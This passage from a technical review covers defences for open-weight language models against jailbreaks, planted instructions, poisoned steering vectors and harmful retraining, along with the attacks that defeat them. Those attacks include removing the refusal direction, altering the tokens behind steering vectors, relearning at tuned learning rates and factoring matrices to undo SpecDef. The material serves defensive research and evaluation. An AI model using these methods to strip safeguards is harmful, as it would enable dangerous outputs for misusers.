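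ACT may work better against jailbreaks than against planted instructions because refusal can be settled at the start of the reply, where the training acts. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the defended model's reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-trained models often went along with the inserted reasoning. Planted instructions are harder because the model can't simply refuse, as it still has to read the surrounding text and finish the user's task.

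In the same experiments, much of the defence on Qwen3-8B amounted to a shift along one direction per layer, and subtracting that shift strongly enough made the model comply with most jailbreaks. This attack requires editing the model's representations, so a customer who can only send text can't carry it out. Shah and colleagues list gradient attacks among the threats they didn't test. ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points when they trained it against jailbreaks, a larger drop than most designers of these defences report.

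### Projecting refusal out of untrusted vectors

Steering also creates a new way to attack a model, because developers can download steering vectors made by other people. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a vector advertised as making a model write in Spanish, for example, could also stop it from refusing harmful requests.

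A developer usually computes such a vector from pairs of example texts. The researchers changed about 6% of the tokens in those texts, mostly to similar words, so that the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction. A user could recompute the vector from the published texts, test it on harmless prompts and find nothing wrong. Across two models and four writing styles, the altered vectors let 20% to 55% of harmful requests succeed, 19 to 51 percentage points more than clean vectors did.

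The defence projects the refusal direction out of the downloaded vector before anyone uses it. This removed an average of 82% of the added attack success, and changed how often the vectors produced the advertised style by at most 9 percentage points. The effect on style was small because the clean vectors were already nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so projection removed little of them.

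Aidakhmetov and colleagues then adapted their attack to a related defence, which rejects any vector that points too strongly against refusal. At the main threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.10, harmful requests succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 55% for an unrestricted altered vector and 4.3% for a clean one. The attacker thus regained only 3% of the lost success. At looser thresholds up to 0.30, the attacker regained no more than 9%.

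That adaptive test covered one writing style on Llama-3.1-8B. It also indirectly supports projection, since it suggests that a vector containing little of the refusal direction can't do much harm. But the attacker was trying to push the vector against the same direction the defence was measuring. If a model's refusals also depend on other directions, an attacker who aimed at those would be a harder test for both defences.

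The defender also has an unusual advantage in this case, because an attacker who publishes a steering vector can't change the copy a developer has downloaded. The developer can inspect the vector, edit it and test it on harmful requests before using it. Someone attacking a chatbot, by contrast, can study the defence and keep changing the prompt.

### Why some defences held

The defences that worked tended to act at the point where the model went wrong. ACT changes the state from which a model starts its reply, and it worked best against jailbreaks, where the main decision is whether to refuse. CounterSteer changes how the model reads planted text. It usually stopped that text from starting a new action, but did much worse when the model settled on a detail the attacker had planted later, while reasoning. Projection removes part of what the attacker supplies.

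How much the attacker had to change to escape also mattered. JBShield flagged an input only if it found two signals, so hiding one was enough. CounterSteer and projection don't classify inputs as attacks or not, so an attacker has to find something harmful that still works after the edit. Escape is still possible, as the false bill entries show, but the easiest method, evading a detector, is no longer available.

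These explanations are less certain because the two groups of defences also differ in who tested them. Outsiders attacked circuit breakers and JBShield, while the researchers who proposed each of the newer defences also designed or chose the attacks on it. JBShield had achieved a perfect score on its own designers' adaptive test. The newer defences may be better, or they may have faced weaker attacks. The steering-vector study is a partial exception, because its main purpose was to present an attack and its researchers had good reason to want that attack to succeed.

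Comparisons that use the same attacker for several defences avoid some of this problem. Against the attackers that Shah and colleagues trained, ACT beat output training in eight of ten comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Against AutoDojo on gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer held the attack success rate to 17.5%, while three defences that only add text to the prompt allowed between 47% and 59%. Changing a model's representations can therefore protect it better than some simpler or more familiar defences against the same attacker, but nobody yet knows how these newer defences would fare against a well-funded outsider.

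## Whether suppressed knowledge returns when the model is trained further

Attackers who have a model's weights can also train it themselves. When this training restores knowledge or behaviour that the developer had suppressed, researchers call it relearning.

Relearning is an attack, but also a good way to find out what a fix did. An attacker has to find erased knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model again, but if the fix only blocked the model's access to the knowledge, the attacker just has to remove the block, which may take very little data. Dang and colleagues suggest that RMU blocks access by adding a lot of noise to the model's representations of hazardous text.

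### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

Early evidence suggested that most unlearning only hid knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues trained unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related public text. After training on medical articles, a model again gave harmful information about biological weapons. After training on general encyclopaedia text about the Harry Potter books, a model reproduced passages from the books word for word. The Harry Potter result is more convincing because medical articles might teach a model some of the relevant biology, whereas a general description of a novel doesn't contain its text. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues also restored forgotten answers with training data that contained none of them.

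It is still unclear why training on unrelated text restores suppressed knowledge so well. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the text's topic has a limited effect and that shared sentence structure matters more. Most researchers had assumed that the topic needed to be similar. Paraphrasing the material before unlearning it, so that it no longer followed a few fixed patterns, made this kind of relearning much less effective.

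Deeb and Roger designed a cleaner test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took facts that unlearning should have removed, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, and split them into two groups. The attacker trains the unlearned model on one group and tests it on the other. Knowing the date of one event barely helps in guessing the date of another, so if accuracy rises on the second group, the information must still have been in the weights. Against the unlearning methods of the time, this training restored about 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

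Many other relearning tests use overlapping material for training and testing, so a higher score may only mean that the model learned something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model.

The best control is a model that never had the knowledge and is given the same further training. Suppose this training raises the unlearned model's score from 26% to 60% and the control's from 26% to 45%. New learning can explain 19 points of the unlearned model's rise, and the other 15 may come from knowledge that survived the unlearning. Without the control, a tester might blame the unlearning method for all 34 points.

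Building this control for a large language model means repeating the original training without the hazardous text, which few researchers can afford. Some studies use smaller or artificial cases instead. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which are vectors that represent the entities and relations in a database of facts and are much cheaper to retrain. It gives the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forgotten facts the same further training, on data that includes none of those facts.

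Low accuracy after relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. The attacker may have trained badly, or the model may no longer work. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on eleven treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on hazardous questions. Some versions regained almost nothing because the treatment had barely changed them, so there was nothing to recover. Others regained little because the treatment had severely damaged their general abilities.

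Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that only 40% to 47% of recovered answers seemed genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text, so a model that picks the right option may still be of little use to someone who needs an explanation.

### How the learning rate changes the result

Some defences are meant to resist retraining itself. RepNoise, a 2024 method, trains a model to represent harmful text as something close to random noise, so that an attacker's training has little to work with. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack. The developer repeatedly trains the model on harmful data for a few steps, checks how it then behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version would behave more safely. The weights θ minimise

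E over attacks A of [ ℓ(A(θ)) ] + λ · L_retain

where A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, ℓ measures how harmful the attacked model is, and L_retain penalises damage to ordinary abilities. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten earlier defences under the same relearning attack in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). The attack was ordinary training, and they varied only the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They stopped each run when the model passed 60% accuracy on hazardous biology questions or after about 510 steps. The next table gives the average number of steps over three runs, with final accuracy in brackets. Gradient difference and NPO are unlearning methods that make the model less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget.

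| Model | Accuracy at start | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| Rerouting | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
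| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| Model trained on filtered data | 40.8% | Not reported | 510 (47.6%) | 126 (61.8%) |
| Untreated Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR's accuracy rose by less than two percentage points in 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it passed 60% after 66 steps. A developer who tested only the lowest rate could have reported in good faith that TAR resists relearning, but an attacker can try several rates in an afternoon and keep the best result.

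The untreated model also improved, from 48% to above 60%, so some of the rise in every row must come from what the training taught, which may include familiarity with the question format. Che and colleagues measured 70% on the same kind of test for a closely related model, which suggests that the untreated model knew more than its starting score showed.

Comparison with the untreated model still shows how many extra steps each defence added to the attack. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack took 20 steps on the untreated model, 30 on RMU and 66 on TAR. At that rate, even the best method in the table for altering a finished model made the attack only three or four times as long.

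The model trained on filtered data is the closest in the table to a model that never had the knowledge. At the highest learning rate, it took 126 steps, compared with 23 for RMU. If RMU had erased the knowledge, one would expect the step counts to be closer. This is a rough control, though, because the filtered model isn't a version of Llama and started with a higher score.

Rosati and colleagues used this comparison to argue for their own method, SpecDef, so they had some reason to want the other defences to fail. But the attack was ordinary training, and one of the defences that failed was RepNoise, which Rosati had helped introduce two years earlier.

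The amount of data an attacker trains on can change the result just as sharply. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained the reasoning model QwQ to stop a deceptive behaviour and to resist relearning it. The model was deceptive at most 4% of the time after an attacker trained it on ten examples, but 83% to 86% of the time after twenty-five.

### Fifteen defences and a longer attack

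Qi and colleagues showed that changing the random seed, the training software or the data could overturn the published results for TAR and RepNoise. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) later asked, in *A Few Steps Further*, what happens if the attacker keeps training.

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences against harmful retraining, twelve of them published since 2025. They argue that all fifteen use one or more of four basic training objectives, which they call templates. Most of the defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, but three try to make the model lose its general abilities if anyone trains it to be harmful.

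| What the developer trains for | Examples | Why longer training may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour after any small change to the weights or representations | Vaccine, VAA, LoX | The attacker can make larger changes |
| Harmful representations that contain little useful information | RepNoise | The attacker's training can build new representations |
| A good outcome after a short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The real attack can last longer |
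| Harmful learning that damages useful abilities | SEAM, SDD | Nothing maintains the link after release |

The first template closely resembles adversarial training for image classifiers:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ)

Here L_align is low when the model is both safe and useful, L_c is low when it keeps its general abilities, and Δ is the set of changes the defence is designed to withstand. For image attacks, the threat model limits how much the attacker can change the image, so a defence only has to work within that limit. But the developer chose Δ to make training practical, and an attacker who holds the model's weights can make changes outside it.

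This argument gives a good reason to expect these defences to fail, but it doesn't prove that they must, because a defence might work far beyond the changes its designers trained for. Zloczower and colleagues therefore tested six of the fifteen: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every attack trained the model for three passes over the same 9,000 harmful requests and answers. A judge model then scored the attacked model's answers to 1,000 new requests for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

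In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences were making almost no difference by then. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

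The figure of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because the smallest increase was 0.022, which would be of little use to an attacker, and each run used a single random seed. The comparison with undefended models is better evidence, because it shows whether a defence still helps at the end of an attack.

VAA is the main exception. It trains the model to stay safe when its weights change, with extra emphasis on the kinds of request it currently handles worst. On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But VAA may have protected Zephyr partly by making it less capable overall. At release, the defended model scored 42.5% on a set of general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model, and its score fell to 37.8% by the end of the attack at the highest learning rate.

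On Qwen3, VAA allowed some harmful behaviour to return, but general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about chance on four-option questions. This is a partial success for the defence, because an attacker who wants a competent assistant gains little from such a model. CTRAP, which is meant to cause this kind of collapse, did less well on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 but general accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. On Llama-2, the attack made a model defended with Vaccine both more harmful and more capable.

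Zloczower and colleagues didn't test TAR, RepNoise or any other method that tries to remove harmful information from representations. They also measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, not whether the models had regained specialised knowledge. Retraining a model to comply may be easier than restoring its knowledge, since it often already knows enough to answer.

### Attacks that need no further training

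Defences against retraining can have another weakness if they assume that an attacker must retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that two such defences, TAR and SEAM, also fail against removing the refusal direction and prefilling the model's reply, two well-known methods that involve no training.

Removing the refusal direction was usually the more effective method. On Llama-3.1-8B protected by SEAM, it succeeded on 73% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. It succeeded less often against TAR, on 26% of requests in one benchmark and 62% in another. For a third benchmark, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test, so neither figure is reliable.

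These rates count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, so they overstate how well any single version works. When Kuo and colleagues chose one version in advance using separate requests, it succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM on the first benchmark and 6% against TAR. By this measure, SEAM still fails badly, but TAR looks fairly good.

Neither defence was designed for these attacks, but both are meant for models whose weights anyone can download, and an attacker can then use whichever method is easiest. Both defences also leave the model's harmful knowledge in place, the same weakness that Zou and colleagues saw in ordinary refusal training. Kuo and colleagues propose removing the refusal direction during the defence's training, much as ReFAT does. This reduced the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%, which is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

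### Moving the changes into minor components

Several researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of a representation change during unlearning. They divided representations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data varies along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

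Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to the minor components were much more likely to last. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the share of a change that relearning reverses is roughly

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along the second.

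Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from each representation before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to make more of its changes along the minor components. MCU can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the small network in each layer away from their original directions. It can also be combined with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training updates.

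The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Deeb and Roger's test, in which the model is trained on 80% of the forgotten facts and then tested on the other 20%.

| Method | Computer security, before → after relearning | Biology, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
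| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

The last row is impressive. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on computer security and 64.0% on biology. Even after relearning, its biology score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score had fallen by less than a percentage point.

Most of the resistance to relearning seems to come from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the score after relearning by about one point, whereas adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered it by 19 points on computer security and 29 on biology. Adding MCU as well lowered the scores by a further 6 and 3 points, respectively. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points on computer security when they added MCU. That comparison overstates MCU's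 benefit, because the model without MCU started at 20.2%, below chance, so part of its larger rise was only a return to chance.

The number of components removed also matters. On the biology questions, removing only two left accuracy after relearning at 36.7%, which is worse than not using MCU. Removing between four and 32 worked well.

The theory predicts only a delay, because the formula approaches complete recovery as the number of training steps grows. If an attacker can reverse the change along a dominant component in 30 steps, reversing it along a component with a hundredth of the variance would take 3,000, which is fewer than Zloczower and colleagues used. But Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components are hard to restore however long the attack lasts, because the training examples pull them in different directions. They also tested MCU against an attack adapted to its use of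 representations. So far only they have attacked MCU, so it hasn't been tested by anyone with a strong reason to break it.

### Updating whole matrices at once

In November 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, proposed keeping existing unlearning losses and changing how training applies them. The usual training software adjusts each weight separately. Spectral updates treat each matrix of weights as a unit. They split the gradient G, the matrix of suggested changes, into separate directions with different strengths:

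G = UΣVᵀ

The matrices U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains their strengths. The update then discards the strengths:

W_new = W − ηUVᵀ

where W is the weight matrix and η is the learning rate. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another has a strength of 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves the weights 100 times as far along the first. A spectral update moves them equally far along both. Like MCU, it therefore puts more of the change into directions that training would otherwise mostly ignore, although Choi and colleagues justify it by the way layers rescale their inputs.

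Their relearning test includes a control that most others lack, a model that never saw some of the facts. Making this model takes little compute because the test uses TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors that a model can learn through brief extra training. They made each model unlearn a tenth of the data and then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten part. They measured recovery by how much of an answer the model needed to see before it could complete the rest.

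Spectral updates reduced recovery for all three unlearning losses tested. With NPO, the unlearned model stayed close to the control throughout the attack. With RMU, recovery was sharper under ordinary updates than under spectral ones. This is fairly good evidence that spectral updates make unlearning harder to reverse in this setting.

Hazardous knowledge may be harder to remove than invented biographies that a model has just learned, because it comes from many documents and the model may use parts of it for other subjects. Even before any relearning, spectral updates barely improved RMU on hazardous biology questions, lowering the score from 30.8% to 30.3%. Also, only Choi and colleagues have attacked the method. Other designers have reported less encouraging results for their own methods. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that its method resisted relearning better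 than several others but less well than a retrained model, and *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method weakens under relearning.

### Simulating longer attacks

If TAR fails because its simulated attacks are too short, a developer could make them longer. The difficulty is cost, because TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update to the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. It repeats two stages:

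1. Train a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, and record the total change in its weights as a vector δ.
2. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without δ added to its weights.

The second stage minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the model's loss on safe answers and α, set to 0.5, balances the two conditions. The vector δ gradually becomes out of date as the model changes, but a theorem suggests that this causes only a small error if the developer replaces it often enough. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, slightly less than TAR.

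In the main test, the attacker trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 200 harmful examples mixed into 800 mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates on one set of harmful requests after training on harmful data from each of three sources.

| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | ToxicDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
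| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did far better than the others when the attacker used BeaverTails, but its simulated attacks had used different examples from the same collection. When the attacker used ToxicDPO, its advantage over ordinary refusal training fell to less than five points on these requests, though it was somewhat larger on two other sets. A developer can't know which data an attacker will use, so the last column may be the best guide to what would happen after release.

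TAR did much worse than ordinary refusal training, which is surprising because TAR was designed to resist retraining. It may not suit this small model, or the researchers may not have found good settings for it, so beating TAR is weak evidence for PATCHER. Ordinary refusal training is the more useful comparison.

PATCHER protected the model better when the simulated attacks were longer. It gave little protection with 50-step attacks and improved quickly up to 300 steps, after which the gains became smaller. It also protected the model for longer than the simulated attacks lasted, since the test attacks ran for 2,000 steps. But its protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

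PATCHER's designers also tried adaptive attacks and attacks of different lengths, but no outsiders have tested it. Their main test trained the model on about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats, while each of the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues used 27,000, counted the same way. PATCHER's code is public, so running the longer attack on it would be easy and informative.

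## Whether resistance to retraining can be certified

Retraining tests show only how long particular attacks took. A certificate of tamper resistance would give a minimum effort for every attack in a stated family. Let τ(θ; A) be the number of training steps that attack A needs to restore a capability in a model with weights θ. The certificate is then a number B such that

τ(θ; A) ≥ B for every attack A in the family

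Certified unlearning, a similar-sounding guarantee, limits how far an edited model can differ statistically from one trained without certain data. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, so that a company can delete someone's records from a trained model without repeating all the training. It doesn't guarantee that an attacker will struggle to teach the model that data again.

### What certified unlearning promises

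Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define the guarantee with two small numbers, ε and δ:

Pr[unlearned weights ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference weights ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The unlearned weights come from training on all the data and then unlearning part of it. The reference weights come from a procedure that never uses the deleted part. Here, that procedure trains on the remaining data and then applies the same unlearning steps. S can be any set of possible weights, and the probabilities reflect the randomness in training and unlearning. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart. With the values that Koloskova and colleagues used, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely for one as for the other, apart from the allowance δ.

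Because S can be any set, it can be the set of weights that a particular attack could retrain within 100 steps. If 1% of reference models are in that set, at most about 2.7% of unlearned models are. Certified unlearning therefore gives a model some resistance to retraining, but only as much as the reference model has. If every reference model can be retrained within 100 steps, almost every unlearned model can be too.

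The May 2026 survey *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* uses the same kind of reasoning. It bounds how much knowledge someone can recover by changing a model's weights by a limited amount, then extends the bound to models that are statistically close to a model that lacks that knowledge. This links the two guarantees, but an attacker who holds the weights doesn't have to keep the changes small.

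The definition also doesn't require the unlearned model to be useful, so a procedure that sets every weight to zero satisfies it. It applies to particular documents rather than topics, so a developer who wanted to remove hazardous biology knowledge would have to list every document that taught the model something hazardous. Even then, the model might infer some of that knowledge from the remaining documents.

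### Unlearning by adding noise

Many certified methods make one large correction to the weights and then add enough random noise to hide any remaining error. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, give each weight noise with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is the greatest possible distance between the corrected weights and the retrained ones. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ. Their method works even if the original data no longer exists, by using a substitute dataset and adding more noise the less the two resemble each other. But the proof requires knowing exactly how different the datasets are, which developers usually have to estimate. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction from a single lowest point. The loss of a neural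 network doesn't have this shape.

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by spreading the noise over many training steps. They first shrink the weights, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀. They then train on the remaining data with

θ_new = θ − γ( clip(g) + λθ ) + ξ

Here g is the gradient, clip limits its length to C₁, γ is the learning rate, λ pulls the weights toward zero, and ξ is fresh noise. Clipping limits how far apart two models can start and how much further each step can push them, and the noise makes the remaining difference hard to detect.

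Without the pull toward zero, T steps are enough if the noise on each weight has variance

σ² = ( 9 ln(1/δ) / ε²T ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

The noise per step is smallest when T = C₀/(γC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, this gives 200 steps, each adding noise with about 1/45 of the variance that a single step would need. The model can recover from some of the damage between steps.

In the main experiments, Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the training data and then continued with ordinary training. A network with about 20,000 weights reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. It reached 50% after 23 passes instead of 30. On a harder set of photographs, they applied unlearning only to the last few layers of a larger network, whose other layers had been trained on public data. This saved only two passes out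 of 34.

They name the number of weights as a limitation. If each of d weights receives noise of size σ, the total change has a length of about σ√d, so for the same σ, the noise in a model with 8 billion weights would be about 630 times as long as in their small network. The method's assumptions don't exclude language models, but these experiments give no evidence that a language model would still work after the noise is added.

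### A guarantee that covers every starting point

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, found that noise can ruin even a fairly small model. When they added noise to a vision transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training didn't restore it.

They trace part of the problem to the standard proof, which covers every possible starting point, including a model with random weights. Suppose T steps of noisy training turn a fully trained model into an accurate unlearned one 99% of the time. The guarantee then also applies to a random model put through the same steps:

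Pr[failure from random weights] ≤ e^ε · Pr[failure from trained weights] + 2δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the random model fails at most about 2.7% of the time. The procedure has therefore trained an accurate model from scratch in T steps, so T can't be much smaller than the number of steps retraining takes. The same argument applies to any unlearning method with such a guarantee if the developer fixes the number of steps in advance.

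Dolgova and Stich describe this as a structural tension, not a strict impossibility. The random model may succeed only 97.3% of the time instead of 99%, and some models might reach the lower success rate much more quickly. The argument also weakens as ε grows. At ε = 5, a 1% failure rate from trained weights puts no limit on the failure rate from random ones, because the bound is e⁵ × 1%, or about 148%.

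By the same argument, the original model may have contributed almost nothing to the savings that Koloskova and colleagues reported. If their certificate covers every starting point, a random network put through the same noisy steps should also reach 40% accuracy after about 10 passes, so retraining would take about 10 passes rather than 18.

Dolgova and Stich estimate how far apart the original and retrained models usually are, and add only enough noise to cover that distance rather than every starting point. They add it to one block of weights at a time to keep the rest of the network intact. When they deleted one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the unlearned model scored 83.4% on test photographs, compared with 86.1% for a retrained one. Unlearning took less than a minute, while retraining took 46.

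The certificate holds only if the distance estimated from ten pairs of training runs is large enough. A different kind of deletion needs a new estimate. For a large language model, ten pairs of training runs would cost far more than the retraining the developer hoped to avoid.

### When training order matters

Most unlearning methods for language models have no certificate, but researchers often still judge them by how closely they match retraining. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that local methods, which use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten, cannot meet this standard. These methods are popular because going through the rest of a language model's training data again takes so much computation.

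The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than data points. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same data by gradient ascent, which worsens their predictions on that data at every step. In the directions that the data covers, each step multiplies the difference between the models by a factor greater than one. With a factor of 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. Two models that far apart can't both be close to the same retrained model, and a method that doesn't know the training order can't correct for the difference.

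Developers rarely run gradient ascent for long, because it eventually wrecks the model, so Yu and colleagues also tested short runs on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in sequence, varying only the position of the dataset to be forgotten, which contained refusals of unsafe requests. After one pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of those refusals fell by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. In most other tests, the models also forgot the data most slowly when they had learned it last. The damage to mathematical ability also varied with the order, by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

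The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, such as noisy fine-tuning or RMU, so it doesn't show that certified unlearning is impossible. But models trained on exactly the same data can respond very differently to the same further training, which makes it hard to predict the result of an attack from the training data alone.

### Slowing training by raising curvature

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues, whose relearning tests defeated ten earlier defences, proposed SpecDef (Spectral Deformation). It leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and is meant to make any further training fail.

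The method relies on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. Suppose the loss for a weight w is ½Lw², where L is the curvature. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηL, where η is the learning rate. If η is greater than 2/L, every step overshoots by more than the previous one and training diverges. An attacker therefore has to use a low learning rate when curvature is high.

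A developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2. The developer replaces it with two layers, which multiply by 2,000 and by 0.001. The output is the same, but a tiny change to the 0.001 now has a large effect. With an input of 1 and squared error as the loss, the curvature for that weight is 2,000², or 4 million, so the learning rate has to stay below 0.0000005. At that rate, another weight with a curvature of 1 would need about 1.4 million steps to get halfway to its best value.

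SpecDef does this to whole matrices. It splits a weight matrix into directions with different strengths, called singular values, and multiplies the largest strengths by a number α. It then inserts a second matrix that undoes the change. This takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters.

Rosati and colleagues prove that the highest curvature of the loss is at least

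σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of the chosen matrix W. The terms σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values that depend on the rest of the network, and the cosines measure how well the matrices line up. As long as none of the other terms is zero, a developer can raise the curvature as high as they like by increasing σ₁(W).

The step from high curvature to slow attacks is less well supported. Rosati and colleagues use standard formulas in which the number of training steps grows with the curvature. These formulas give a number of steps sufficient for training to succeed, but a certificate of tamper resistance needs the minimum number that any attack must take.

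Still, SpecDef did well in their tests. They used a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, ordinary training brought the model above 60% accuracy in about 120 steps at the lowest learning rate and about 30 steps at the others. With SpecDef applied to five layers at α = 10,000, the model broke down within about 13 steps at all five learning rates. Benchmark scores before any attack changed by at most one percentage point, even with α at a billion.

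Resisting training on harmful requests was harder. Some runs still succeeded at α = 10,000, and every run broke down only at α = 1,000,000. Rosati and colleagues also tried three training methods that adapt to curvature, and all of them failed when α was high enough. But setting α too low can help the attacker. At one learning rate, the attack using Muon, one of these methods, took an average of 316 steps without SpecDef and 140 with α = 1,000.

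### How an attacker can restore fast training

None of these attackers tried to undo the change before training. The simplest way is to multiply the two matrices back together, which in the earlier example turns 2,000 and 0.001 into 2 again. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prove that a more general attack would still work even if a defender tried to disguise the extra matrix.

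The attacker splits each matrix into k matrices. If the largest singular value was M, the singular values of the new matrices need not exceed M^(1/k). For M = 10,000 and k = 4, each new matrix has a largest singular value of 10, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. This adds at most (k − 1)n layers to an n-layer network. The defender can freely raise M to a million, but the attacker then needs only six matrices instead of four to keep that value at 10.

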